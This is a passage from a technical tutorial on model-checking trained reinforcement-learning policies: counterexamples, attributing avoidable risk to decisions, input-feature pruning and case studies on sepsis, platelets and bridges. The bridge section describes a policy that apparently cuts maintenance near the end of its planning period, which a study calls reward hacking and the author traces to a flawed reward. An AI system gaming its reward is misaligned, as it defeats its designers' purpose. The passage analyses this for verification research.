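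Much of the work with COOL-MC, including the 2026 studies of sepsis treatment and bridge maintenance, keeps the whole chain and asks questions about it. For the robot, a developer could ask:

`P=? [ !"icy" U "crash" ]`

The answer, 0.03, is the probability of a crash without ice beforehand, so the other 0.10 must come from runs that reach ice before crashing. This is as informative as the list of runs, but only because the developer thought to ask about ice, and searching for a counterexample doesn't require such a guess.

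For the robot with a limit of 0.12, the four approaches would give:

| Approach | Model searched | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Li | induced chain | both crashing runs, total 0.13 |
| Ji and Filieri, with equal costs | MDP | slow on ice, push on, crash: 0.16 |
| Gross and Spieker | induced chain | fast on the dry fork; fast on ice |
| COOL-MC queries | induced chain | a probability for each question asked |

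### What a minimal counterexample leaves out

A small counterexample narrows the search for a repair. If a repair leaves every choice in a critical subsystem unchanged, that subsystem stays in the chain and the limit is still broken, so a successful repair must change at least one of those choices. In {s0, s2, crash}, the robot has only one action at s0, so the repair must change the robot's action on ice.

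Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2013), in *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, make the same point about PRISM models. They consider sets of runs or states of limited use for manual debugging, so they instead compute the smallest set of PRISM commands that breaks the limit. To correct the model, an engineer has to change at least one of these commands. In a large model, one command such as "go fast on ice" may stand for thousands of states, so the result is much shorter. With a learned policy, though, the command usually describes the environment correctly, and the policy's mistake is choosing it. *Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches* (2019) automates a similar idea by having a verifier pass the core of each violating chain back to the program that proposes the next candidate.

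Changing a choice in one counterexample may not be enough. Suppose a worn tyre raises the crash probability for going fast on the dry fork from 0.05 to 0.10. The dry run now has probability 0.06 and the icy run still has 0.10, so each breaks the limit of 0.05 alone. The smallest counterexample contains only the icy run. After the developer makes the robot go slow on ice and charge, it still crashes with probability

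0.06 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068,

and a second search is needed to find the fault on the dry fork.

A minimal counterexample can leave out more of a policy's risk when the policy is more dangerous. If a policy crashes with probability 0.60 and the limit is 0.05, the search can stop after covering about a twelfth of that probability.

Ji and Filieri address this by adding blocking clauses, which are conditions that forbid the solver from using some of the transitions it has already selected. The equivalent in the state-based program above is to set x(s2) = 0. For the robot with the worn tyre, the solver would then find the dry run. The two counterexamples share no state where the robot has a choice, so the developer knows straight away that both decisions have to change.

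For the original robot, the same block leaves a probability of only 0.03, and the solver reports no solution. This proves that every counterexample passes through the icy fork. On the full MDP, forbidding "fast" on ice would lead the solver to the low-battery crash, which is not a fault of the trained policy.

In their 2023 experiments, Ji and Filieri generated an average of 6 to 21 counterexamples in each round of practice. The solver took an average of 0.08 to 3.9 seconds per problem on a laptop. The abstract models had only 30 to 149 states, so we can infer little from these times about how long the solver would take on a chain with a million states.

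Blocking clauses work best when a policy has a few distinct faults. Suppose instead that the 0.13 came from thirteen different crashes with probability 0.01 each. Any six of them would exceed 0.05, which makes 1,716 minimal counterexamples, and the solver's choice among them would be arbitrary. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* proposes grouping similar runs, which helps more in this case. One way is to collapse each loop into a single step. In the example with spinning wheels, the infinitely many icy crashes would become one entry with probability 0.10, next to the dry crash with probability 0.03.

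## Which states and actions are responsible for the unsafe probability

A counterexample shows where a policy's crashes happen, but a state can lie on many crashing runs even if the policy made no mistake there. For example, every crashing run of the delivery robot passes through its start state, where it has only one action. To find the decisions worth repairing, a developer has to compare each action the robot chose with the others it could have taken in that state.

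The trained policy crashes with probability 0.13 and the safest possible policy with probability 0.032. The difference, 0.098, is the avoidable risk, the part of the crash probability that different actions could remove. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, call this quantity the attributable value and treat it as the total responsibility. There are several ways to divide it among the robot's decisions, and they give very different answers.

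### Three measures on the robot

The simplest measure of a state's responsibility is the total probability of the crashing runs that pass through it. This is 0.03 for the dry fork (s1) and 0.10 for the icy fork (s2). A developer can compute it from the induced Markov chain alone, by multiplying the probability of reaching the state by the probability of crashing from there. The measure identifies dangerous states but ignores the other actions available in them. In a longer model, it also counts the same crash once for every state on the run.

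The developer could instead change one action at a time and check the policy again after each change. On the dry fork, switching from fast to slow lowers the crash probability from 0.13 to 0.124. On ice, the same switch raises it to 0.19, because the robot then enters s3, where the network's choice to push on leads to a crash with probability 0.4, compared with 0.25 for going fast on the ice. A developer who tested each change separately would therefore switch to slow only on the dry fork, and the robot's crash probability would still be far over its limit.

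Going fast on ice looks sensible only because the network would make a worse mistake afterwards. To judge the decision by itself, assume that the robot acts as safely as possible from the next state on. Let V(s) be the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the crash probability if the robot takes action a once and then follows the safest policy. The notation is that of Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, applied here to crashes instead of goals. The gap of the policy's decision in s is

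g(s) = Q(s, π(s)) − V(s).

On ice the gap is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23, and on the dry fork it is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01. A decision's avoidable share is its gap multiplied by N(s), the expected number of visits to the state in one run. The share is 0.4 × 0.23 = 0.092 on ice and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 on the dry fork.

| Decision | Crashing runs through the state | Reduction from this change alone | Avoidable share |
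|---|---|---|---|
| s1, fast | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| s2, fast | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.092 |
| s3, push on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.13 | −0.054 | 0.098 |

The row for s3 is zero because the trained policy never reaches that state. Once the developer makes the robot go slow on ice, pushing on in s3 has an avoidable share of 0.4 × 0.38 = 0.152. The developer therefore has to recompute the shares after every repair.

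This half-repaired policy also shows why the effects of single changes are hard to interpret. Charging in s3 would lower its crash probability by 0.152, going back to fast on ice would lower it by 0.06, and slowing down on the dry fork would lower it by 0.006. These reductions add up to 0.218, but only 0.158 is avoidable, because the changes at s2 and s3 would prevent some of the same crashes. The avoidable shares do add up to 0.158, with 0.152 for pushing on, 0.006 for the dry fork and nothing for going slow on ice.

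### Why the shares add up to the avoidable risk

Reinforcement-learning researchers know the general result as the performance difference identity, and the proof is short. Write S₀, S₁, …, S_T for the states of one run, where S_T is either a crash or the goal. V is 1 at a crash and 0 at the goal. The change in V over the whole run is the sum of the changes at each step:

V(S_T) − V(S₀) = Σ [V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)], summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

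Now take the average over all the policy's runs. The average of V(S_T) is the policy's crash probability x(s0), so the left side becomes x(s0) − V(s0), the avoidable risk. On the right, look at the steps that start in one particular state s. The average of V over the next states is Q(s, π(s)), by definition, so each such step adds Q(s, π(s)) − V(s) = g(s) on average. A run contains N(s) of these steps on average, which gives

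x(s0) − V(s0) = Σ N(s) · g(s), summed over all states.

For the robot, this is 0.13 − 0.032 = 0.092 + 0.006. The effects of chance cancel out. When the robot leaves the start, V rises from 0.032 to 0.04 if the fork is dry and falls to 0.02 if it is icy, but the average stays at 0.032. Only a decision worse than the best available one contributes to the difference. No share can be negative, because V(s) is the lowest of the Q values in s.

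A decision has the same gap whether or not a crash follows. A robot that speeds across the ice and arrives safely has still taken 0.23 of unnecessary risk. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) supports this way of counting. It argues that raising the probability of a bad outcome is a reason for responsibility, separate from causing the outcome. Conversely, a crash on the dry fork is weak evidence of a mistake, because a slow robot would crash there four-fifths as often as a fast one.

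To compute the shares, a developer runs one minimum query on the MDP to get V for every state, and solves a set of linear equations on the induced chain to get the expected visits. The query is the harder part because the full MDP may not fit in memory even when the induced chain does, as with the 10×10 collision grid.

A reference policy can then replace the safest one. If V and Q describe the crash probability under the reference policy, then by the same proof the shares add up to the difference between the two policies' crash probabilities, as long as every run ends. Individual shares can now be negative, which happens where the trained policy makes a better choice than the reference policy.

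*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) uses a similar substitute. It compares a learned controller with the best of several hand-designed ones under the same network conditions, so that an outage that hurts every controller does not count as a failure. In one scenario, the learned controller Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, a conventional controller. The true optimum may be better still, so this comparison gives a lower bound on the avoidable loss.

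### States where every action is equally dangerous

Suppose the icy fork is a bridge on which the robot crashes with probability 0.25 at either speed. The crashing runs across it still have probability 0.10, and {s0, s2, crash} is still the smallest critical subsystem. But the gap between the crash probabilities at the two speeds is now 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so changing speed on the bridge would not prevent any of that 0.10. Only the 0.006 from the dry fork is avoidable. The lowest achievable crash probability has risen to 0.124, so no repair to the policy can meet the limit.

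Sometimes a state has no good action because of an earlier decision. For example, the robot with the broken charger goes slow on ice and then has only one possible move in s3. That move is forced, so its gap is zero. The gap on ice is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so going slow there has an avoidable share of 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

### An agent that stays safe by not finishing

For the robot, the safest policy is also the most likely to deliver the parcel, because every run without a crash reaches the goal. But in Frozen Lake, the game on slippery ice, an agent can also stay safe by never trying to reach the goal.

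The network that Gross and colleagues trained in 2022 falls into the water with probability 0.18, always from cell 6 of the 4×4 grid, whose cells are numbered 0 to 15, row by row. Cell 6 lies between two holes, and the network chooses "left" there. On the ice, the agent moves as intended only about a third of the time and otherwise slips at a right angle to the chosen direction. In cell 6, choosing left or right therefore carries a one-in-three chance of falling in immediately, while choosing up or down carries a two-in-three chance. No other choice is better than the network's, so its gap is zero even though every fall follows it.

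On the standard map, suppose each of the three possible directions has probability exactly 1/3. A policy that maximizes the chance of reaching the goal then falls into a hole with probability 3/17, or about 0.176. An agent that always chooses "up" in the top row never falls in, because it only slides back and forth along that row, which has no holes. The lowest achievable probability of falling is therefore 0, so the whole 0.176 counts as avoidable.

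All of the unsafe probability comes from the start cell, in the top left corner. If the agent chooses "left" there, it bumps into the wall or slips down to the second row. The gap of this decision is only 1/84, but the agent spends about 14.8 steps per run in the start cell, so the decision contributes 14.8 × 1/84 ≈ 0.176. Changing "left" to "up" based on this result would stop the agent from ever falling in, but it would also stop it from ever reaching the goal.

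The result is very different if the developer compares the policy with the best possible chance of reaching the goal. Given the optimum that Gross reports, an agent that has to reach the goal could avoid almost none of the trained network's 0.18 unsafe probability, and on the idealised map every gap is zero.

Blame therefore needs a baseline that includes the task. In PRISM notation, the developer would compute the gaps for

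`Pmax=? [ !"water" U "goal" ]`

instead of `Pmin=? [ F "water" ]`. The result depends on how much the task demands. If the robot's owner insists on fast driving on dry roads, for example, the lowest achievable crash probability is 0.038. The 0.006 from the dry fork then stops counting as avoidable, and only the 0.092 from the ice remains.

Including the task creates a problem with agents that never finish. The agent that slides along the top row always has a 14/17 chance of reaching the goal if it starts acting well from the next step. None of its moves reduces that chance, so every gap is zero, but it never reaches the goal. The identity does not apply here because the runs never end. A deadline fixes this because each wasted step then lowers the best remaining chance of success. But the values also depend on the number of steps left, which makes the computation larger.

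### Decisions that have to change together

Changing the action on ice removes the avoidable share of 0.092 only if the robot also charges in s3. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, can account for this dependence. It adds the players one at a time and averages each player's contribution over all possible orders.

Mu and Najib use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among agents. For each group of agents, they compute the lowest probability of the bad outcome that the other agents could achieve while the group keeps to its strategy. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so both would have failed, and crashed, with probability 0.12. Responsibility for the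 remaining 0.88 is split into 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second, because the first had the better chance of stopping.

The same calculation works with the robot's states as players:

- Keeping only "fast" on ice raises the lowest achievable crash probability from 0.032 to 0.124.
- Keeping only "push on" in s3 also raises it to 0.124, because going fast is then the best choice on ice.
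- Keeping both gives 0.124 again.

The two decisions therefore get 0.046 each and the dry fork gets 0.006, for the same total of 0.098. The developer can use this result to spot the risk at s3 before the robot has been there. But the number of groups doubles with every extra state, so an exact calculation over thousands of states is infeasible.

Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, also treat states as players, but they explain a single failing run in a system without probabilities. Their optimistic version assumes the best choice in every state the run did not visit, and their pessimistic version assumes the worst. Suppose that going fast on ice always causes a crash, as does pushing on, but charging never does. If the failing run starts on ice and goes fast, the optimistic version puts all the responsibility on the icy fork,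 much as the avoidable share does. The pessimistic version divides it equally between the icy fork and s3.

The choice between optimistic and pessimistic values also affects how hard they are to compute. For requirements of the form "never crash", Baier and colleagues list a polynomial-time method for the optimistic values, but computing the pessimistic ones is #P-complete, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

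An older definition of responsibility, from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and blame*, counts how many decisions have to change. A decision has degree 1 if changing it alone would prevent the outcome, and degree 1/(k + 1) if changing it works only after at least k other changes. If the outcome is that the robot breaks its limit of 0.05, the decisions on ice and in s3 each have degree 1/2, because the developer has to change both. The decision at the dry fork has degree 0, because correcting the other two already lowers the crash probability to 0.038, within the limit. The degree helps a developer who only wants to meet the limit, but it doesn't measure how much each decision contributes to the crash probability.

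### Which decisions to check first

All these calculations assume that the developer knows what the network does in each relevant state. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, developed a method for choosing which states to query first, known as importance-driven testing. It ranks each state by the difference between its best and worst actions, assuming the safest continuation after either one:

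rank(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over the actions a available in s

The robot's states have ranks of 0.38 for s3, 0.23 for s2 and 0.01 for s1. The tester queries the network in the highest-ranked states, removes from the MDP the actions the network did not choose there, and recomputes the lowest and highest crash probabilities. The policy breaks the limit if the lowest probability is above it, and meets the limit if the highest is within it. Otherwise, the tester ranks the states again and repeats the process.

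On the robot, the first query settles the matter. At the start, the crash probability could be anywhere from 0.032 to 0.19. The network's answer in s3 is "push on". After the tester removes "charge", the best choice on ice is to go fast, and the lowest possible crash probability for the whole trip is

0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.124.

The policy breaks the limit whatever the network does at the two forks. For a network that charges in s3 and goes slow on ice, two queries would be enough to prove that it meets the limit, because the crash probability would be at most 0.038 whatever the network did on the dry fork.

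The ranking measures how much the decision in a state could matter, not whether that decision is to blame for the unsafe probability. State s3 ranks first even though the trained policy never visits it, and its initial rank would be the same if the network chose correctly there. Pranger and colleagues want a verdict for every possible starting state, so they reasonably ignore how often the policy visits each one.

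Experiments in 2024 tested an agent that had to avoid lava on a slippery grid with 196 states. After 33 queries, every state had a verdict, with 145 safe and 51 unsafe. Choosing states at random required querying nearly all of them.

They also tested drone controllers on a model with 25,517 states, requiring a safety probability of 0.95, and separated avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. At the three lower noise levels, the controllers were safe from every state where safety was possible. At the two highest levels, they were unsafe from 15 and 775 states where a better policy would have been safe.

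For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the guarantee no longer held because an untested state could be dangerous.

When the MDP is available, computing the gaps is more reliable than asking a language model which decision was at fault. Gross and Spieker (2026) used V and Q values to grade language models' answers to simpler questions, such as which action is best in a given state. Of three open-weight models, a reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-sized one passed 70%, and one with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing.

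### Platelet orders in a blood bank

A developer can already do much of this analysis with COOL-MC on a more realistic problem, as Gross's 2026 study of platelet ordering shows. Platelets keep for only about five days. The model is based on a Dutch regional blood bank, and the policy chooses an order each weekday but cannot order at weekends. Each day takes two steps, one for the order and one for the demand, so a bound of 200 steps covers 100 days.

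Gross found that the trained policy has a 0.029 probability of running out of stock within that time. The lowest achievable probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so almost all of this risk is avoidable if stockouts are the only concern.

But a blood bank could avoid stockouts by ordering far too much, so Gross also checks how often the store fills up, as a sign of potential waste. The trained policy fills the store with probability 0.0105. The reported optimum is 0, which a bank could also achieve by never ordering anything. It is unclear whether a single policy attains both optima. As with Frozen Lake, a fairer baseline would account for the whole task, for example by taking the lowest stockout probability among policies that waste no more than the trained one.

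Gross also asked how often a stockout comes without warning:

`P=? [ tinv>=5 U<=200 "empty" ]`

Here `tinv` is the total stock. The probability is 0.015, so in about half of all stockouts the stock stayed at five units or more until it suddenly ran out. A manager watching for low stock would have had no time to react. The optimal stockout probability is close to zero, though, so a policy with larger reserves could still have prevented nearly all of these stockouts.

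An order arrives the next morning, so the store can be empty in the morning only if the policy ordered nothing the day before. At weekends, ordering nothing is the only possible action and its gap is zero, so a stockout on a Sunday or Monday morning must result from earlier orders. Before a stockout on any other morning, the policy could have ordered more. The published results do not show how many stockouts belong to each group.

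Action labelling, which marks each state with the policy's choice, lets a developer ask about such cases. For example,

`P=? [ F ("pr0" & "monday") ]`

gives the probability that the policy ever orders nothing on a Monday. Gross used the labels to compute how long it takes for each order size to appear. Seven sizes never appear at all. An order of 19 units takes about 4 × 10⁸ steps on average, or more than half a million years, so it can hardly contribute to the stockouts in the first 100 days.

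Labels show which actions come before a failure but not whether another action would have been better. All of the robot's crashes follow the label "fast", for example, but replacing "fast" with "slow" at both forks raises the crash probability from 0.13 to 0.184.

Gross tested one such replacement by changing every order of 14 units to an order of 6. This affected 11.8% of the reachable states. The stockout probability went from 0.029 to 0.0287, a difference that could come from rounding alone, and the probability of a full store went from 0.0105 to 0.0103. Gross concludes that the policy places these orders when it already has plenty of stock.

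That may be right, but there are other possible explanations. The policy may rarely visit those states, since 11.8% of the states can account for much less than 11.8% of the time. The rest of the policy is also unchanged, so it can make up for a small order by ordering more the next day. And the replacement tests only whether 14 units were more than the blood bank needed. To find out whether 14 were too few, Gross would have had to try a larger order.

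## Which input features the policy's decisions depend on

The avoidable shares show that most of the robot's unnecessary risk comes from going fast on ice, but not why the network selects that speed. It may never have learned to respond to its surface sensor, or it may respond in the wrong way. To find out, developers change one input at a time and observe the effect. Suppose the robot's network has three inputs: its position, the road surface (0 for dry, 1 for icy) and the battery level.

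COOL-MC supports five ways of doing this:

| Method | What the developer alters | What stays fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature pruning | the first-layer weights of one input, all set to zero | other weights, environment model | new checked probability |
| Remapping | the value that the network receives | all weights, environment model | new checked probability |
| Coarsening | the same, with one value standing for a range | all weights, environment model | new checked probability |
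| Permutation importance | one input, swapped for its value in another state | all weights, other inputs, the chain | how often the action changes |
| Saliency | one input, by a tiny amount | all weights, other inputs, the chain | slope of the network's output |

The first three may change which actions the network chooses, so the tool has to rebuild the induced chain and check it again. Permutation importance and saliency describe the network's behaviour in one state at a time and need no new chain.

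### Cutting an input out of the network

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, combined feature pruning with model checking. Each neuron j in the first layer starts from a weighted sum of the inputs,

zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ fᵢ

where fᵢ is the value of input i, Wⱼᵢ is its weight and bⱼ is a constant. To prune input i, the tool sets Wⱼᵢ to zero for every j. If the checked probability was m before pruning and is m̂ afterwards, the difference m̂ − m measures how much the policy relied on that input for that property.

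In their 2024 experiments, Gross and Spieker reported the effect of pruning one input in each of five benchmarks. When an agent that had to avoid moving obstacles no longer received its own x-coordinate, its probability of avoiding collisions fell from 0.68 to 0.25. A taxi agent still finished two jobs with probability 1 without the passenger's x-coordinate, and a stock-trading agent still never went bankrupt without the selling price.

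Pruning an input by setting its weights to zero has the same effect as always feeding the network a zero for that input. Pruning is therefore a special case of remapping, and its result depends on what zero encodes. For example, suppose a repaired robot goes fast on the dry fork, goes slow on ice and charges in s3. Pruning its surface input has the same effect as a sensor stuck on "dry" and raises the crash probability from 0.038 to 0.13, which makes the sensor look vital. If the designer had used 0 for icy and 1 for dry, pruning would have the same effect as a sensor stuck on "icy" and would lower the crash probability to 0.032, making the sensor look slightly harmful.

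Zero can also be a value that never occurs, such as a heart rate of zero. Even when zero is possible, the results can be odd. In the platelet study, pruning the input for the freshest stock made a stockout more than eleven times as likely, although a blood bank that sees no fresh stock should order more. A developer can avoid relying on zero by remapping the input to each of its possible values in turn and reporting the range of results.

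Pruning one input at a time also misses duplicates. Suppose the repaired robot has two ice sensors and goes slow if either detects ice. Pruning either sensor alone changes nothing, but pruning both raises the crash probability by 0.092. The Shapley value, which the previous section used to divide responsibility among decisions, would assign 0.046 to each sensor. The number of combinations is again a problem. A network with 47 inputs, like the one in the sepsis study, has about 140 trillion subsets of inputs, and each would need its own chain.

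### What causes crashes, what the policy uses and what it needs

The original robot goes fast at both forks. Pruning its surface input changes neither decision, and the crash probability stays at 0.13. This result shows only that the policy ignores ice, even though ice makes a fast crossing five times as dangerous. Because the decision on ice also has an avoidable share of 0.092, the developer can conclude that the network should respond to the surface input.

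Work on Shapley values in reinforcement learning makes a similar distinction. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that applying Shapley values to a policy explains how features contribute to its decisions, but not to its performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore computes separate explanations for the agent's behaviour, its results and the results it predicts. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the Shapley values for results divide among the features the difference in expected return between an agent that observes every feature and one that observes none.

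A developer can learn which features make a state dangerous without using the network. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a risk category for each state of the MDP and then trains a decision tree to predict the category from the state's features. Such a tree could identify ice as a danger to the robot even though the trained network's decisions do not depend on ice.

Whether a policy needs an input depends on the task. The robot can meet the limit without its surface sensor, because the safest policy goes slow at both forks, but it needs the sensor to go fast on dry roads and still meet the limit.

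Pruning an input can't show whether a policy needs it, because the rest of the network stays as it was when trained with that input. To find out, a developer would have to retrain the network without the input. If the new policy does as well as the old one, the input wasn't needed. A worse result is weaker evidence that the input was needed, because the training may have gone badly.

### Querying importance along a run

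Permutation importance measures how often the network's action in a state changes when one input takes values from other states:

Iᵢ(s) = share of the values v for which π(o with fᵢ = v) ≠ π(o)

Here o is the list of inputs in state s, and v runs over the values that input i has elsewhere. Suppose dry and icy readings are equally common. For the repaired robot, the surface input then scores 1/2 at both forks, because half of the swaps change the speed. The change is dangerous on ice but makes the robot slightly safer on the dry fork, and the score doesn't reflect this difference because it only counts changed actions.

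The scores become more useful once they are attached to the chain as labels. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations*, combined explanations with model checking in this way, and the 2026 case studies build on that work. COOL-MC can label each state with its most important input, and the developer can then use the label in a PCTL query. For the robot, one such query is

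`P=? [ F ("icy" & !"imp_surface") ]`

The result is the probability that the robot ever makes a decision on ice for which the surface is not the most important input. For the original robot this is 0.4, the same as the probability of reaching ice at all, because the surface never changes the robot's action. For the repaired robot it is 0, as long as the surface is more important than position and battery level in every decision on ice.

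### Sepsis treatment and the previous dose

Gross used both pruning and permutation importance in the 2026 sepsis study. The network first learned to copy an optimal policy computed by Storm, then trained further with a shield that allowed only optimal actions. Under the trained network, patients survive with probability 0.8751, which is the maximum for any policy in this model. The minimum is 0.633.

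One of the 47 inputs is the amount of intravenous fluid the patient received in the previous four hours. Pruning it reduced survival more than pruning any other input, and permutation importance ranked it first in 93.4% of the model's 717 states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to how well the patient's organs are working. Such a policy could fail in a hospital where past doses and patients' conditions are related differently.

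Gross also checked the query

`P=? [ F "imp_input_4hourly" ]`

and got a probability of 1. This adds little, because a run only has to pass through one state with the label, and nearly all states have it. A stricter query would be

`P=? [ "imp_input_4hourly" U ("survived" | "died") ]`

which gives the probability that the previous dose is the most important input at every step until the outcome.

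These results don't show that anything is wrong with the policy's decisions, although the worry about generalisation is reasonable. The policy's survival probability equals the optimum, so by the identity in the previous section, every decision it makes in the states it reaches has a gap of zero. No policy could lower the remaining 0.1249 probability of death in this model, so there is no violation that the previous dose could explain.

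The importance scores may also be inflated. Doctors tend to give more fluid to sicker patients, so in the records large previous doses tend to appear alongside certain signs of illness. Swapping doses between states can pair a large dose with a mildly ill patient. Each state in this model has one fixed list of 47 values, so the network was probably never trained on such a pair, and its response may be arbitrary. Units could matter too. If the network receives doses in millilitres, with values in the hundreds or thousands, and severity scores in single digits, swapping doses changes its input far more than swapping severity scores does.

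Even a correct ranking doesn't show what rule the network follows. A policy that repeats the last dose and one that always reduces it would both depend heavily on that dose. Each state is already labeled with the fluid level the policy chooses, and comparing that level with the previous dose could help a developer tell the two policies apart. The labels do show that the policy doesn't give everyone the same treatment, since it gives nothing in 32.4% of states and the maximum amount of fluid, without drugs to raise blood pressure, in 20.4%.

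The most useful follow-up would be to retrain the network without the previous dose. The other 46 inputs may well be enough to tell the states apart. If survival stayed at 0.8751, the developer would know that the policy doesn't need this input, and could deploy the retrained version, which doesn't depend on past doctors' habits.

### Bridge maintenance and the end of the planning period

The policy in Gross's bridge maintenance study, also from 2026, does have avoidable failures. It manages three bridges for 20 years. Each bridge has a condition rating from 9 (excellent) down to 0 (failed), which starts at 7 or above. Every year the policy chooses nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge, within a budget that renews every four years. Under this policy, the probability that any bridge fails is 0.0355, but the best possible policy would reduce it to 0. Gross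 made up most of the deterioration rates, so these figures describe the model, not real bridges.

To see what the network responds to, Gross computed the saliency of each input, |∂π(o)/∂fᵢ|, which is the absolute slope of the network's output with respect to that input. The table below gives the average over all reachable states. The slopes aren't directly comparable because they are measured per unit, and one unit is a third of the scale for the position in the budget cycle but only a twentieth for the year. Multiplying each slope by the input's range roughly corrects for this.

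| Input | Average slope | Range | Slope × range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.530 | 20 | 50.6 |
| Position in budget cycle | 2.410 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Bridge 1 rating | 2.089 | 9 | 18.8 |
| Remaining budget | 1.457 | 10 | 14.6 |
| Bridge 2 rating | 1.278 | 9 | 11.5 |
| Bridge 3 rating | 0.882 | 9 | 7.9 |

The position in the budget cycle drops from second place to last, so its high rank in the original list may be mostly due to its units. The three bridges share a scale, so their relative order doesn't change.

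Gross concludes that the policy is biased towards bridge 1. The evidence is strongest in states where one bridge is in bad condition (rated 3 or below) and the other two are rated 5 or above. If bridge 1 is the bad one, its rating has the steepest slope of all the inputs, as it should. If bridge 2 is the bad one, bridge 1's rating still has the steepest slope, and if bridge 3 is the bad one, bridge 3's rating ranks only sixth.

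But the policy may depend less on bridge 3's rating only because it routinely gives that bridge more thorough maintenance. Its most common plan, chosen in a third of all states, is minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance on bridge 3. The bridges also differ in the model, so a good policy wouldn't necessarily treat them alike. Computing each bridge's failure probability separately would test this directly. If bridge 3 accounts for most of the 0.0355, the policy is neglecting it.

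Coarsening shows how little a steep slope can mean for safety. Gross replaced bridge 1's ten ratings with three: the network read any rating from 0 to 3 as 2, from 4 to 6 as 5, and from 7 to 9 as 7. The bridges themselves still deteriorated through all ten levels. This is a remapping in the form that Gross and colleagues defined in 2022,

τ(q, i) = π(q, μ(i))

where i is the true rating, μ(i) is the rating that the network receives, q stands for all the other inputs and τ is the resulting policy. The failure probability hardly moved, from 0.03547 to 0.03542, even though bridge 1's rating had the steepest slope of the three.

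Gross infers that inspectors could rate bridge 1 on a three-point scale without making this policy less safe. That follows for this policy in this model, with these three groups. The result doesn't show that the policy could do without the rating altogether, because Gross didn't test it with the rating fixed at a single value. The study also suggests shrinking the environment model to three or five ratings. The evidence for this is weaker, because the test coarsened only the network's input. A model with three ratings would need new deterioration probabilities, and it couldn't distinguish a bridge that has just become poor from one that is about to fail.

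Gross changed the year given to the network so that it always fell in the last four-year budget cycle. The network saw year 16 in years 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, year 17 in years 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, and so on. The failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.07535, whereas it stayed at its baseline when the year was always from one of the earlier cycles. Gross interprets this as reward hacking, or collecting reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, because the policy saves money near the end, when it receives no penalty for a bridge that fails after year 20.

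The remapping was well designed because it moved years by whole cycles, so the year and the position in the cycle still matched, as they always had in training. In another test, Gross fixed the position in the cycle and let the year run on. About three quarters of the time, the network then received combinations that otherwise never occur, such as the first year of a cycle in year 6. In this test, the probability of running out of money varied between about 1 and 49 in ten million, but it's hard to say how much of this variation reflects what the policy would do with correct inputs.

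So the policy very probably does cut spending when its inputs indicate that the period is about to end. It is less clear whether this is reward hacking. An unmaintained bridge loses at most one rating point a year, so a bridge rated 5 in year 16 can't fail before year 20. An optimal policy for this reward would also spend less on that bridge. The fault is in the reward, which places no value on the condition of the bridges when the period ends.

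Nor is 7.5% the risk of the policy as trained, which reads the year correctly. The harm from its late savings falls mostly after year 20, where the model doesn't count it. A developer could measure that harm more directly with a query such as

`P=? [ F (year=20 & "any_serious") ]`

which gives the probability that some bridge is rated 3 or below at the end. If it is much higher than the same figure for year 16, the policy is handing over a worse network of bridges than it used to maintain.

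### Connections and neurons inside the network

Developers can also prune connections deeper in the network. In the taxi benchmark, Gross and Spieker (2024) could remove more first-layer connections without affecting safety when they started with the smallest weights than when they chose at random. No layer was consistently the most important. The unpruned taxi finished two jobs with probability 1. Gross and Spieker report that this probability rose slightly when they had removed about 42% of the first layer, and suggest that pruning could make a policy safer, but the rise can only have been a partial recovery from an earlier drop.

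*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves more generally that pruning individual weights cannot worsen the certified bounds on a policy's robustness to altered observations. On three simulated robotics tasks, pruning improved certified robustness by up to 25% while the policies kept at least 95% of their normal performance. However, a policy can be robust in this sense and still be unsafe. The original robot is perfectly robust to errors in its surface sensor because it goes fast whatever the sensor reads. Pruning the repaired robot's sensor input would make it equally robust but more than triple its crash probability.

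Instead of removing connections, Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, looked for neurons that are active together. They first used model checking to collect the states that matter for a property, then ran the network on those states and computed the correlation between every pair of neurons, including the input neurons. The correlations form a weighted graph. To rank the neurons, they used PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages:

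PR(n) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σₘ Aₘₙ PR(m)/D(m)

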